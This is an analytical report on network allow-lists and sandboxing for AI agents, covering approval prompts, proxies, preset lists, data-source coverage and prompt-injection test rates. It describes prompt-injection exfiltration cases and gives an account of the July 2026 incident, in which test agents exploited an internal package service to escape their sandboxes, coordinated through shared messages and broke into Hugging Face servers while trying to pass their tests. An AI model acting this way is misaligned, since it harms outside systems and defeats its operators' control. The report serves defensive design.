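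It is still uncertain whether people would judge those rare prompts well. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. The prompts would also have to show people what they are allowing, as Yan's did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The code editor Zed shows one way to make the question clearer. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, its agent can request access to a single website or write access to a single folder, and must give a reason. The user can grant the request for one action, for the current conversation or permanently. Zed advises users to refuse overly broad requests and tell the agent to ask for less. The permanent option goes against NVIDIA's advice. On Windows, the agent can't request access to a single website for its commands, so it has to ask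 for the whole internet.

The approver should also be somewhat cautious about the stated reason, because the agent writes it. An attacker who has influenced the agent could make it give a persuasive but false reason, which is why Anthropic hides such explanations from its classifier. The name of the website or folder is more reliable because the sandbox enforces it.

A single grant also limits the harm a mistaken approval can do. If the parser agent gets access to one package registry, its code still can't contact other sites or write outside the project, whereas a command that runs outside the sandbox can do anything the user can. But access to a site lets the agent send data there, so the user has to know what the site accepts as well as what it provides.

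## How an allow-list works and what still gets through it

The protection an allow-list gives depends on what the proxy checks, and on what the listed sites can do with the requests they receive.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the parser agent runs a command that downloads a package. The request goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. Docker's *Network policies* and Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describe two such proxies. Between them, they cover these steps:

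1. The proxy decrypts the request. Most web traffic is encrypted, which would hide everything except the name of the site. The sandbox trusts certificates that the proxy issues, so the proxy can read the request and encrypt it again before sending it on.
2. It compares the destination with the list and refuses the request if nothing matches. Docker's proxy can also check the numeric address behind a name, because a harmless-looking name may lead to a machine on the private network. It skips this check for domains the user has explicitly allowed.
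3. It checks the method, a word in each web request that states the kind of operation. GET asks for content, while POST, PUT and DELETE usually send or change something. One of Cloudflare's examples refuses everything except GET.
4. It adds any credentials the site requires. The agent gets its package without ever seeing the password.
5. It records the request. Docker's log shows each site, the rule that matched and the number of requests.
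6. It forwards the request and returns the answer to the sandbox.

Few products apply every check. Docker filters only by destination, while Cloudflare lets developers run their own code on each request. Some programs reject the proxy's certificates. For these programs, Docker lets users exempt a site from decryption, but the proxy then can't add credentials or inspect what the agent does there.

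Having the proxy add credentials outside the sandbox keeps an attacker from stealing them, but the agent can still use them through the proxy. If the credentials allow deleting packages, the agent can delete packages, so the account they belong to needs narrow permissions.

### Domains, paths and methods

The simplest rule allows a whole domain. A narrower one allows a single path, the part of a web address after the domain. The firewall for GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, accepts both kinds of rule, so an administrator can allow one project's folder on a package server and leave the other folders blocked.

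Paths matter most on storage services that many customers share. Google's cloud storage keeps different customers' files under one domain, `storage.googleapis.com`. GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* includes only four folders on that domain, such as one for Dart programming language packages. The ready-made lists in GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* and in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code cloud sessions include the whole domain. Both also include Amazon storage addresses, so an attacker with an Amazon account could rent space at an address that is already on the list.

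Narrower rules take more work to maintain. GitHub's list has 20 entries for numbered storage hosts that hold the output of automated jobs. If GitHub added a twenty-first host, someone would have to add another entry. A single wildcard would avoid this, but it would also allow access to every other customer's storage on the same Microsoft service.

Products also interpret rules differently. A GitHub entry for a domain covers its subdomains, but a Docker entry doesn't unless the user adds a wildcard. When two rules conflict, Docker applies the more specific one. Treasure AI applies the first rule that matches, so a broad permission placed above a narrow block cancels the block. An administrator who copies a list from one product to another could easily allow more than intended.

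Method rules are easy to write, but a method is only a rough guide to what a request does. A GET request can carry private data in its address, and a POST request may only read. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, receives both reads and changes at one address. Claude Code's cloud proxy rejects GraphQL requests and directs the agent to an interface with a separate path for each repository. This probably makes the limits easier to enforce, but it disables common commands for pull requests and issues, and a few GitHub features have no alternative.

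The proxy also needs upkeep. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports an outage in June 2026, after a change to the default configuration. The sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection the agents needed, so new projects with default settings couldn't start agents. Projects with custom setups kept working.

### The ready-made lists

A user who turns on internet access in Codex's cloud version chooses one of three starting points:

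- an empty list, to which the user adds domains;
- "Common dependencies", a preset that the user can extend;
- all domains.

The user can also limit requests to GET and two other methods, HEAD and OPTIONS, which retrieve information about a page or server. This limit is separate from the allow-list, so it can apply even when every domain is open.

The preset, which made Willison uneasy at its launch, still had 71 domains in May 2026. They differ greatly in who can publish on them:

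| Kind of site | Examples from the preset | Who can publish there |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | `github.com`, `gitlab.com`, `bitbucket.org` | Anyone with an account |
| Package registries | `npmjs.org`, `pypi.org`, `rubygems.org` | Anyone with an account |
| Container registries | `docker.io`, `ghcr.io`, `quay.io` | Anyone with an account |
| Large companies | `google.com`, `azure.com`, `microsoft.com` | Mainly the company, but customers on some subdomains |
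| Single projects | `swift.org`, `json-schema.org`, `ruby-lang.org` | The project's maintainers |

OpenAI doesn't state whether an entry covers subdomains. The preset includes `githubusercontent.com`, which would be of little use if the entry covered only that exact domain, because GitHub serves files from its subdomains. If `google.com` works the same way, the agent can reach Google Docs, where anyone can publish text, and Google Forms, which anyone can use to collect text.

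The preset still blocks simple attacks. In OpenAI's example of prompt injection, a bug report leads the agent to send private code to an outside testing site. That site isn't among the 71 listed sites, so both the preset and the limit on methods would block the request. An attacker who knew the preset could choose a listed site instead.

Other products have similar choices but different defaults:

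| Product | What the agent can reach by default | Ready-made list | Setting for all domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Nothing, once setup ends | Optional | Yes |
| Claude Code cloud | Package registries, code hosts, cloud services | On by default | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries | On by default | Yes, by turning off the firewall |
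| GitLab Duo remote flows | GitLab's own domains and the local machine | Optional | No |

Kiro's *Internet Access* describes similar tiers for another coding agent: essential connections, common dependencies and the open internet. GitLab's default is one of the most restrictive, but GitLab warns that its optional allow-list is broad enough for someone to exfiltrate data through it.

When GitHub's firewall blocks an agent from contacting an unlisted site, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. A reviewer can then decide whether the list lacks a useful site or the agent did something suspicious. By default, each repository's administrators can add their own entries to the list, but the organisation's owners can prevent this.

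GitHub says its firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, within the GitHub Actions environment where the agent runs. It doesn't cover the setup steps or MCP servers (add-ons that connect an agent to other tools and data). GitHub also says a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall entirely.

### Opening the network only during setup

A coding agent often needs the network mainly to install packages at the start. An operator can open the network for that phase and close it before the agent starts work, as Codex cloud does by default. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* shows how to do this in a running sandbox. In its example, the developer's program allows two domains, installs the packages and then blocks all web requests.

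In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a setup script can install packages before the agent launches, and Anthropic then saves a copy of the disk. Later sessions start from that copy for about a week, so they need network access less. The script can't download packages if the user has set network access to "None".

This order helps against prompt injection because the agent reads the bug report only after internet access has been turned off. But installing a package can run code written by strangers, and Codex cloud installs packages with full internet access. A malicious package could send out whatever the setup script can read. A short allow-list during setup would reduce that risk, but someone would have to maintain it.

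Phases also suit some tasks better than others. If the parser agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, the operator has to reopen the network or restart from setup. Reopening the network lets the agent send data out after it has read both the private code and a stranger's bug report. Restarting with an empty context is safer but discards work.

### What a list doesn't stop

An allow-list filters text by the site it comes from, but an allowed site can host text from untrusted people. The parser agent has to read its bug report on a code-hosting site, so that site must be on the list. Anyone who can file a report there can then try to instruct the agent. A path rule that allows only one project reduces the number of people who can do this, but outsiders still can if they're able to write in that project.

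Data can also leave through a listed site that accepts uploads. InfoQ (2026) describes a case in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file caused the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was on the list, and the agent couldn't have worked without access to that domain.

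The domain check let the agent use an attacker's account on an approved domain. Anthropic replaced the check with a proxy that accepts only the credentials issued to the agent's session. A service that holds accounts for many people needs some check of this kind, because all the accounts share the same address.

Even a site that accepts no uploads receives the agent's queries. A search for a patient's name and diagnosis discloses both to whoever runs the database. This is a privacy problem even without an attacker, and it becomes theft if an attacker can see the queries. Blocking POST requests doesn't prevent this, because the search terms can be part of the address. Docker also warns of domain fronting, in which traffic appears to go to a listed domain but reaches a different one.

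Sometimes nothing enforces the allow-list. GitLab's sandbox has no setting that allows every domain, but if the sandbox can't start, GitLab by default runs the agent without it. The agent can then contact any site its host machine can reach, including sites that aren't on the administrator's list, and the only sign is a warning in the job's log.

GitLab lets administrators require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox can't start. This doesn't guarantee sandboxing for projects that supply their own software image or setup script, because those projects control the program that GitLab checks for. GitLab also recommends restricting outbound traffic on the machine or network where the jobs run, where a firewall would still apply if the sandbox failed.

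An allow-list that works correctly may also cover less than its owner assumes. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub traffic and connectors to outside services don't pass through the list, so they still work even with network access set to "None". Storing a password for a site can open that site to the session even if the list doesn't include it. Anthropic documents these exceptions, but the list itself doesn't show them.

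Mode names can also mislead. In Docker's experimental policies, as documented in March 2026, "allowlist" mode lets the agent reach everything except blocked destinations, while "denylist" mode refuses everything except listed sites. New sandboxes started in allowlist mode, with private networks blocked but the public internet open.

### The July 2026 incident

A listed service may also have wider access than the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious known case, which happened while the company was testing its models' hacking ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but some tasks required packages, so OpenAI let the agents contact a package service it ran on its own network, JFrog's Artifactory.

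According to OpenAI's technical report, agents would get packages from Artifactory, an internal service, instead of public registries, which reduced their outside access and made installations more reliable. But Artifactory could reach the internet, because it had to download the packages.

In July, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass their tests. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

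METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through Artifactory and that 700 of them joined the attack. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the explanation of how the network controls failed comes from OpenAI itself.

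The sandboxes were separate, but Artifactory connected them to each other as well as to the internet. OpenAI had given the agents a shared password to download packages, and that password also let them store files there. In May, agents began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, and they didn't need to exploit any flaw to do so.

The trouble began when the network limits made some tasks impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get internet access through Artifactory. Another needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking other agents for it.

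In the exposure formula, a blocked request is a reason for a person to choose a looser tier. These cases show that a capable agent may also look for a way around the block. An operator can make this less likely by checking that the data for each task is available and by giving the agent an acceptable way to report that it can't finish.

Fixing individual flaws didn't keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI found the first compromise of Artifactory on 5 July, withdrew the shared password from new work and blocked the vulnerable functions. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another flaw and regained access, because Artifactory still had the internet connection that made it useful to them.

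OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment. It acknowledges in its report that the lack of direct internet access "proved insufficient" when agents could reach and exploit other services. OpenAI no longer allows high-risk work to access the internet, even through an intermediary, except for a cached service that some tasks need. It is also adding a second network barrier outside the sandbox, so that a single failure doesn't open a route to the internet.

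Most coding agents are much less likely to cause such an incident. The models involved ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, on tests that rewarded finding security flaws, and some worked for far longer than those products allow. The underlying weakness is common, though. InfoQ (2026) points out that approved services create the same risk for conventional software, but an agent can search those services for an unintended way out.

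### Judging an entry by what it can reach and accept

Before adding a site, an operator should ask who can put content on it, what it accepts from the agent and what it can contact. The table scores three possible entries on these questions, using rough judgements from 0 (none) to 2 (almost unrestricted).

| Entry | Content from strangers | What it accepts from the agent | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
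| Read-only database mirror on the operator's network | 1: records may contain text that outsiders submitted | 0: queries stay inside, and nothing can be stored | 0: no outbound connection |
| Live interface to an outside database | 1: the same records | 1: its operator receives every query | 1: the server is online, but a query shouldn't make it contact other sites |
| Code-hosting site | 2: anyone can publish | 2: files, comments and whole repositories | 2: it can run programs and notify other services |

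The mirror's scores are based on a setup in which a separate process copies the data in and the agent can't write to it. The live interface is harder to score from outside. A statistics office's tables may contain no free text, but a scientific database may accept files for analysis, which would raise its second score.

Adding up each row is misleading, because hostile text may arrive through one entry and private data may leave through another. A list with 20 harmless mirrors and one code-hosting site therefore gives private data nearly the same way out as a list with only the code-hosting site.

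An operator can lower an entry's score by restricting how the agent uses it. Claude Code's cloud proxy handles GitHub API requests only for repositories the user has attached to the session. If those repositories are all private, anything the agent uploads through the proxy should be visible only to people who already have access, which would lower the second score to 1. The first score stays at 2 with the default list, because the agent can still read files from any public repository.

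By the same test, OpenAI's package service would have scored 2 in every column, because it supplied strangers' code, accepted files from agents and could reach the internet. A true mirror would have refused the agents' files and had no outbound connection. A separate process would have copied in approved packages. But an agent couldn't have installed a package until someone had added it.

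## What agents can do with curated data services and with the open web

How much an agent is limited by a closed set of sources depends on the task. A protein database may contain everything an agent needs to identify a protein, but it won't help with a software bug reported yesterday. Open web access would cover both tasks, because many reference data services are on the public internet. An operator who allows only selected sources therefore needs to know how much work the agent can still finish.

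### Looking up a known record

Reference data services work best when the answer is an entry in a record. For example, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) offers a common interface to 38 databases of genes, proteins and other biomedical data. A program sends a search term, gets back a list of identifiers and requests the records with those identifiers. A separate NCBI tool, BLAST, takes a DNA or protein sequence and finds the most similar sequences in a database.

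In *GeneGPT*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) taught a language model to make these requests by putting worked examples in its prompt. The model was Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code, not today's coding agent of the same name. They tested it on nine kinds of genetics question, with 50 questions of each kind, and compared its scores, which run from 0 to 1, with published results for the new Bing, Microsoft's web-searching chatbot.

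| Question | NCBI databases (GeneGPT) | Web search (new Bing) |
|---|---|---|
| Official name of a gene, from an alias | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Converting a gene's database code to its name | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Which gene a DNA variant belongs to | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Where a gene is | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Where a DNA variant is | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Which genes play a part in a disease | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 1.00 | 0.97 |
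| Where a DNA sequence fits in the human genome | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Which species a DNA sequence comes from | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Bing scored close to zero on variants and sequences. A long string of DNA letters is too specific for a search engine to have indexed, whereas BLAST is designed to match such strings. Bing did better on genes and diseases, probably because many web pages discuss them.

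The two systems differed in more than their data source. They used different models, and only GeneGPT had worked examples. People graded Bing's answers, while GeneGPT's were graded by a stricter automatic check. These differences could easily explain a gap of 0.05, but hardly a gap from 0 to 1.

The experiment also provides little evidence about access policy, because NCBI's interface is public and an agent with open web access could send the same requests if it knew how. For this kind of task, an agent limited to an allow-list that includes the right database can do nearly as much as one with open web access.

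An agent with access to a database may still be unable to use it. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that GeneGPT's method became less accurate with smaller models, which wrote faulty web addresses or misread the records they retrieved. In *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, questions about specialised databases remained among the most difficult for newer models, even with tools. These questions require a model to find the right record among similarly named ones and understand how the database organises its data. Tools helped much more with questions about papers, patents and clinical trials.

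### Combining records

Some questions require several lookups in sequence. To find the function of the gene associated with a DNA variant, a model has to look up the variant to identify the gene, then look up the gene. Jin and colleagues wrote a set of such questions, GeneHop, and showed that their model could carry out these sequences after seeing only simple examples. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) sets out the requests needed for each type of GeneHop question. For example, to find other names for a gene from a stretch of its DNA, the model has to use BLAST and then query a database.

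Chains like these work well in reference data services because the records share identifiers, so one record contains the exact key for the next. Two web pages may use different names for the same gene. *BioTool* (2026), a dataset of requests to biomedical databases, covers NCBI's ELink, which finds records in one database that relate to a record in another. It also covers UniProt, a protein database that a different organisation maintains. An agent can complete a chain only if the allow-list includes every service the chain uses.

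The web also has material that nobody has entered into a database, such as the spreadsheets and figures that researchers attach to their papers. An agent with open access can reach these files but may not read them correctly. *LABBench2* found that tools helped models answer questions about such attachments, but that models did much worse on these questions than on questions about the main text of papers. It suggests that the variety of file types is the cause.

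### Finding an obscure fact

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that each describe something through several clues and have a short answer that is easy to check. Agents were originally tested on the live web, which makes scores hard to compare. *UniACE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents, notes that pages change, move or disappear, so two agents may face different tests.

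Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. They built it in three steps:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. This left 1,005 questions, after they dropped those for which o3 found no evidence or they couldn't download a page.
2. Fourteen students checked the pages. If a clue lacked support, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. The work took over 400 hours, and 830 questions passed.
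3. To make the search harder, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for them.

The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 pieces of evidence per question.

An agent's score depends heavily on its search tool. With a keyword search, GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.9%. A search tool that matches text by meaning raised these scores to 35.4% and 70.1%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence directly, it answered 93.5% correctly, so most of its earlier failures came from not finding the right documents.

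Agents have since closed most of that gap. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.9% with GPT-5.4. Its search tool picks out the most relevant snippet from each long passage and lets the agent read more of the source when needed. The same model scored 84.7% with a different set of search tools. In a separate test, a smaller model answered 80.1% of the questions with CORE but only 4.6% with no tools, so nearly all its answers depended on the documents.

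A closed collection can therefore support very difficult research if it contains the evidence. BrowseComp-Plus guarantees this by selecting documents for questions whose answers are already known, but someone writing an allow-list has to choose sources before knowing what users will ask. The 94.9% measures how well an agent searches a complete collection, not how often a real list would be complete.

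Two other tests use collections that nobody built around the questions. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) identifies 232 BrowseComp questions that English Wikipedia alone can fully support. For the other test, researchers moved BrowseComp-Plus questions onto ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents, and kept only the questions for which they could confirm every step of the reasoning. *CMASS* (2026), which applies the same approach to several benchmarks, explains that finding a passage with the right answer isn't enough, because other parts of the question may still have no support.

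| Collection | Documents | Questions with confirmed evidence | GPT-5.4 with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 | 830 | 94.9% |
| English Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 51.3% |
| ClimbMix | 553 million | 57 | 68.4% |

The third column is the better guide to allow-lists. An agent limited to English Wikipedia would have complete evidence for 232 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, or 18%. If it answered 51.3% of those correctly, it would get about 9% of the whole benchmark right. It might answer a few more questions correctly from partial evidence or memory.

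ClimbMix's 57 questions are only 7% of the 830, but the collection probably holds good evidence for more of them. Each question had to pass an automatic check, a check by a separate agent and a human review, and some questions with good evidence may have failed one of them. The 68.4% is also imprecise because it is based on only 57 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 79%.

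BrowseComp's questions are deliberately obscure, so an agent limited to a short list of sources should do better on ordinary research tasks. But the figures illustrate how far a large, respectable source can fall short when a question has several parts.

### Following recent events

A statistics office can supply the latest official unemployment rate, usually some weeks after the month it covers. News of a factory closure this morning, or of politicians' reactions to the figures, appears on the web long before it reaches a reference data service, if it ever does.

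*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of source in a public information service at the University of Iceland. The service was preparing to use Google's Gemini models to answer questions about a referendum, planned for August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the European Union. The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate. The service answered each one twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers.

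| Measure | Expert articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, among all reviews | 71% | 81% |
| Accurate, where the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, where the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Answers with at least one source that a reviewer flagged | 6% | 35% |

The web's main advantage was that it nearly always had something relevant. Reviewers judged both versions for 179 of the questions, of which 82 were answered only by web search and eight only from the articles. When the articles had no answer, the model usually reported that. For questions the articles covered, the answers were at least as accurate as those from web search and needed less editing, although the two versions didn't answer the same set of questions.

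The last row of the table isn't a fair comparison, because reviewers could flag an article only for being out of date but could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The web figure is still worrying by itself. Reviewers objected mostly to opinion pieces and partisan outlets, and the web version never cited the country's most widely used news source.

An archive that ends in 2013 is also a weak example of curation, and a maintained one would surely have contained more of the answers. But the archive's age doesn't seem to fully explain the missing answers, because the articles lacked them for 55% of the questions about historical context, where an old archive should do relatively well.

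The web version's prompt already included a list of trusted sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with and without the list. It raised the share of citations to listed sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. A list in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for one that a proxy enforces. An enforced list would have brought the share to 100%, but the experiment can't show how many answers the service would have lost.

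None of these experiments tests the same agent on the same tasks under both an enforced allow-list and open web access. Einarsson and colleagues come closest because they kept the service and the questions the same, but their closed version used a single archive. Operators who want to know how much a particular list limits their agent would have to run the comparison on their own tasks.

### Solving an unfamiliar software error

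Suppose the parser agent installs its package and the tests fail with an unfamiliar error message. A documentation service can describe how each function should behave, and a package registry can list the available versions. But the cause may be a version conflict that the package's maintainers didn't know about when they wrote the documentation.

When an agent hits an error, someone else has probably had the same problem, and the solution may be in the project's issue tracker, on a forum or on a personal blog. The error message makes a good search term because every user sees nearly the same text. The issue tracker is usually on one of a few code-hosting sites that the ready-made allow-lists already include, but an operator can't predict which blog will have the answer.

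The agent can also read the package's source code, which is on disk after installation, and try other versions if the sandbox can reach the registry. Neither needs the wider web, so an allow-list may hinder a coding agent less than it hinders an agent that follows the news. This is a judgement based on how programmers work, because the experiments above don't measure how often a coding agent needs the wider web.

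Code-hosting sites are useful here because anyone who finds a fix can publish it. For the same reason, a code-hosting site scored worst for content from strangers in the earlier comparison of allow-list entries.

### When the web contains the answers to the test

Test scores can make open search look more useful than it is. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent that searches for help with a question may find the question itself with its answer, which is called search-time contamination. In BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, the agent has to find documents that support an answer and put them together.

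In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model that searches the web in many steps, because they could inspect every page it read. The last column of the table comes from their counts of questions whose answers the agent found online.

| Benchmark | Score without search | Score with search | Answer found online |
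|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |

Finding a leaked answer sharply raised the agent's accuracy. On MedMCQA, its current answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found a leak and 79% one step later.

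Wang and colleagues estimate the resulting inflation on Humanity's Last Exam at up to 4%. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where the search found no pages from sites that host benchmarks. The lower score may only mean that those questions were harder. The agent found the answer itself for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two percentage points to its score.

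Contamination also explains only part of the gain from search. Without the leaked questions, the MedMCQA score falls from 87% to about 85%, still far above the 72% the agent got on the full set without search. The true effect of contamination could be larger, because the detection method missed about one in six leaks in a hand-checked sample. It could also vary by subject, since medical exam questions are unusually common on revision sites.

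*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, to estimate how many answers are easy to find. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five results contained both the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3%, but that figure includes ordinary pages that happen to state the fact.

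Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial research agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so a high rate of leaks doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in score. Step Deep Research had leaks on nine questions and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

The third agent, Valyu, had no leaks and scored 87%. It appears to search restricted or curated sources such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. The lower score isn't good evidence against curated sources, because the three agents use different models and there is no score for Valyu without search to compare against. Curation doesn't prevent contamination either. Valyu's leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark whose questions come from PubMed papers.

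A fair comparison of allow-listed and open access would need to block the benchmark's answers in both conditions. Otherwise the agent with open access may score higher by finding those answers online, which it couldn't do for a customer's new question.

### How much of the work a list covers

The coverage of an allow-list is the share of tasks for which it includes every source needed. A list can include most of the sources people use and still have low coverage, because one missing source can stop a task.

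Suppose each task needs five sources, and each source has a 0.9 chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The chance that all five are there is:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59**

The list has 90% of the sources but fully covers only 59% of tasks that need five sources. If each task needed six, about the number of evidence documents for a BrowseComp-Plus question, the list would fully cover 53%. To cover 90% of five-source tasks, it would need about 98% of the sources. Users may move any task that lacks a source to the open tier, so 59% coverage could raise *q* in the earlier exposure formula to as much as 0.41.

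The sources a task needs tend to belong to the same field, so their chances of being on an allow-list aren't independent. A question about a protein may need a protein database, a gene database and a few biology journals. Whoever writes the list will probably include all of these if they know the field well enough to include one, and may miss them all if they don't.

Coverage depends heavily on how much the gaps overlap, even if each of the five sources is missing for exactly 10% of tasks. If the gaps all fall on the same tasks, 90% of tasks have everything they need. If no task lacks more than one source, the gaps affect 5 × 10% = 50% of tasks, so coverage is 50%. If the gaps are independent, coverage is 59%, near the bottom of the possible range. When gaps cluster by field, coverage is likely to be higher than 59%.

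Clustering also means the same people keep running into the gaps. A geneticist might never notice the allow-list, while a colleague who studies land ownership finds it useless. An average of 90% would hide this difference. The colleague would have good reason to ask for open access on every task.

The calculation also assumes that each source is irreplaceable. If either of two sites could supply each fact, and each site had an independent 0.9 chance of being on the list, the chance that at least one is listed would rise to 0.99. Coverage of five-fact tasks would rise to 95%. The ClimbMix results fit this pattern. With CORE, GPT-5.4 found only 20% of the relevant documents but answered 68% of the questions, because many documents repeat the same facts. Fewer sources carry obscure facts and fresh news, so gaps in a list matter more for them.

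An operator can estimate an allow-list's coverage by sampling finished tasks, recording which sites each one relied on, and counting the tasks whose sites are all on the list. This estimate may be too low, because an agent that used an unlisted site might have managed with a listed one. Rerunning the same tasks with the list enforced would show how many the agent can still complete.

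## What open browsing exposes an agent to

Open web access fills most of the gaps in an allow-list, because the agent can look anywhere for a missing source. It also creates three separate risks:

- **Hostile instructions:** a page may contain text meant to take control of the agent.
- **Harm to others:** the agent may damage outside systems or deceive people, because it can reach them.
- **Planted content:** a page may contain false information that someone published for AI systems to find and repeat.

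If an operator replaces open access with a list of three read-only reference data services, the main benefit is preventing harm to others, because an agent can't attack a system it can't contact. The listed services and anything they can reach remain exposed, which is how OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026.

The allow-list reduces the risk from hostile instructions because fewer people can write text that the agent will read, and an agent that does follow a hostile instruction has few places to send data. Records that outsiders submitted and the user's own files can still contain such instructions.

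An allow-list protects against planted content only by limiting who can publish what the agent reads. Blocking outgoing data doesn't help, because a false figure does its damage when the user believes it. The protection therefore depends on how carefully each listed service checks its records. This ranking is a judgement based on how each kind of harm happens, not on an experiment comparing them.

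### How often attacks on browsing agents succeed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports attack success rates for browsing agents. Anthropic tested four models in Claude Cowork, using 110 environments that each contained an attack. It made 10 attempts per environment, or 1,100 per model, and a program checked whether each attack had worked.

| Model | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Environments with a success | Successful attempts, auto mode |
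|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode combines the automatic reviewer with probes, which check incoming content for planted instructions. Cowork always runs the probes, so the first two columns describe the models, not the product.

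Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them, so the attackers couldn't adapt to these models. Even for attacks that aren't adapted to the model, zero successes in 110 environments is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% of environments, at 95% confidence.

Older models also account for much of Fable 5.1's attack success rate without safeguards. When a request resembles dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's filters pass it to an earlier model. About 16% of attempts were passed on this way, and they produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an earlier model took over and 0.9% otherwise, though attacks that trigger a filter may differ from the rest. An operator who chooses a model for its resistance to injection may sometimes get a less resistant one.

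Adaptive attackers can do much better. In November 2025, Anthropic tested an attacker that tried and combined many techniques, giving it 100 attempts in each browser environment. The attacker succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 with new safeguards, and 8.0% of the time without any.

The September system card reports a test on coding agents in which Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran two versions of an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5 without probes, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts. The newer one, which Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Probes reduced that to 18.21%, but the newer attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

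Anthropic considers this a stress test because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. These are fair reasons not to expect rates of 90% in practice, but the comparison shows that a low rate against one attacker may not hold against a better one.

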